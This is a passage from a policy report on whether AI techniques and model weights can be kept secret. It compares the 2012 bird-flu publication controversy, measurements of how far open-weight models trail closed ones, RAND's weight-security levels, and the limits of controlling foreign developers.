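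The advisory board reversed itself on 30 March after reading revised manuscripts and new data. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

The Dutch government went further than the American one, telling Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export of controlled knowledge and required a licence. He objected, then applied, and received the licence in late April. *Science* published the paper in June, six months after the first request to withhold it. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed a licence, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had.

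The details stayed out of the journals for four to six months. Other controls still worked after publication, because anyone who reads the papers still needs the virus, a high-containment laboratory and years of training, and many governments restrict who may hold dangerous strains. The scientists also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted a year. It applied to people who had agreed to stop, so officials didn't have to control what anyone read.

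### How far open models trail closed ones

AI has had no single event like the Soviet test to show when rivals caught up. The closest regular measurement compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI estimated the gap in May 2026 using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching.

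In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of AI models. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a newer estimate, from October, for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

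| Source | What it measured | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

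AISI saw the gap narrowing, since it had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. Its July result came too early to show how quickly open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* quotes Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, who expected in August that China would have an equivalent of Mythos by the end of 2026 or early 2027, a gap of roughly eight to eleven months.

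The true gap may be larger than these tests suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the post, though, companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

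Even so, a few months is enough to matter. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### What the gap says about rediscovery

The gap is the time until anyone can download a model of similar ability, so it helps show how long guarding the invented laboratory's weights is useful. If an open model matches them after six months, guarding the file protects little after that, unless the laboratory's model has a special skill that the open model lacks.

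The short gap between rival models' scores is a poor measure of how soon someone else finds the same technique. A developer can match a rival's score with more data or a different method. It can also learn from published papers and from engineers who change jobs, or distil the rival's model. Anthropic has accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). If the accusations are true, the gap is short partly because developers had access to closed models. A government could deny outsiders that access by keeping its model secret, so the gap would understate how long a well-hidden model might stay ahead.

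Release dates also don't show how long a company has used a technique privately. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A technique in such a model might be a year old before any public comparison could detect it.

A competitor may have found a technique long before an open model shows it, because the competitor is also closed or lacks the chips to use the technique fully. Epoch AI's data offer slight evidence of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a leading model between 5 and 19 February 2026, and the models' scores were within 1.4 points of one another, well inside the margin of error. Companies that reach the same level within two weeks have probably solved many of the same problems, though not necessarily in the same way.

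The value of a secret technique also shrinks with ordinary progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power needed for training gives the same gain as about eight months of everyone else's progress. The public estimates can't show whether rivals would find that particular method in the meantime.

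### Whether laboratories could resist theft

A rival can steal the files instead of rediscovering what they contain. RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to malicious USB cables. It also reported that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

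In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below Rand security level 3 (SL-3). The assessment came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in the Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices and thinks they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

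These assessments describe defences and do not prove that a state has stolen anything. Successful thefts might never become public, because the most advanced intrusions typically go unnoticed for years, according to RAND.

A secret government model could be easier to guard than a commercial one. RAND bases its levels on the assumption that a company must keep its model online for customers, which limits how far it can isolate the weights. The invented laboratory could keep them on machines with no internet connection, at least until officials wanted hospitals to use the model. But government control does not guarantee secrecy, and RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

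Techniques are harder to guard than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways techniques could leak, many of them through people. An engineer might mention a technique at a conference or leave it on a screen that a visitor can see. They found no strong link between a technique's value and how hard it is to steal, and experts at their workshop said that something as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, which the Manhattan Project used. At the two highest levels, this would mean isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow research as well as reduce leaks.

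Someone who steals only an AI technique still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, just as Soviet scientists needed uranium to build a bomb. Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent of plutonium, but they have many civilian buyers, and better techniques reduce the number a developer needs. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one of its models. That figure excluded earlier experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

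### Developers abroad

None of the American tools would stop a foreign developer from using or publishing a technique that it found on its own. Z.ai's engineers in China have signed no American secrecy agreement and need no American permission to post weights they trained themselves. Export controls can limit the chips and know-how they receive, and American prosecutors can charge foreigners who steal secrets, but neither measure can make a published file secret again. Prosecutors also rarely get to try people whose governments refuse to extradite them.

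Foreign governments can restrict their own researchers, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier. A column in Business Standard reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has met large technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models, and that legal scholars there have considered a law that could keep some systems from the public. If China did this, its strongest models would disappear from public comparisons. The measured gap between open and closed models would then probably widen, even if Chinese laboratories had already found the techniques that the US government was trying to keep secret.
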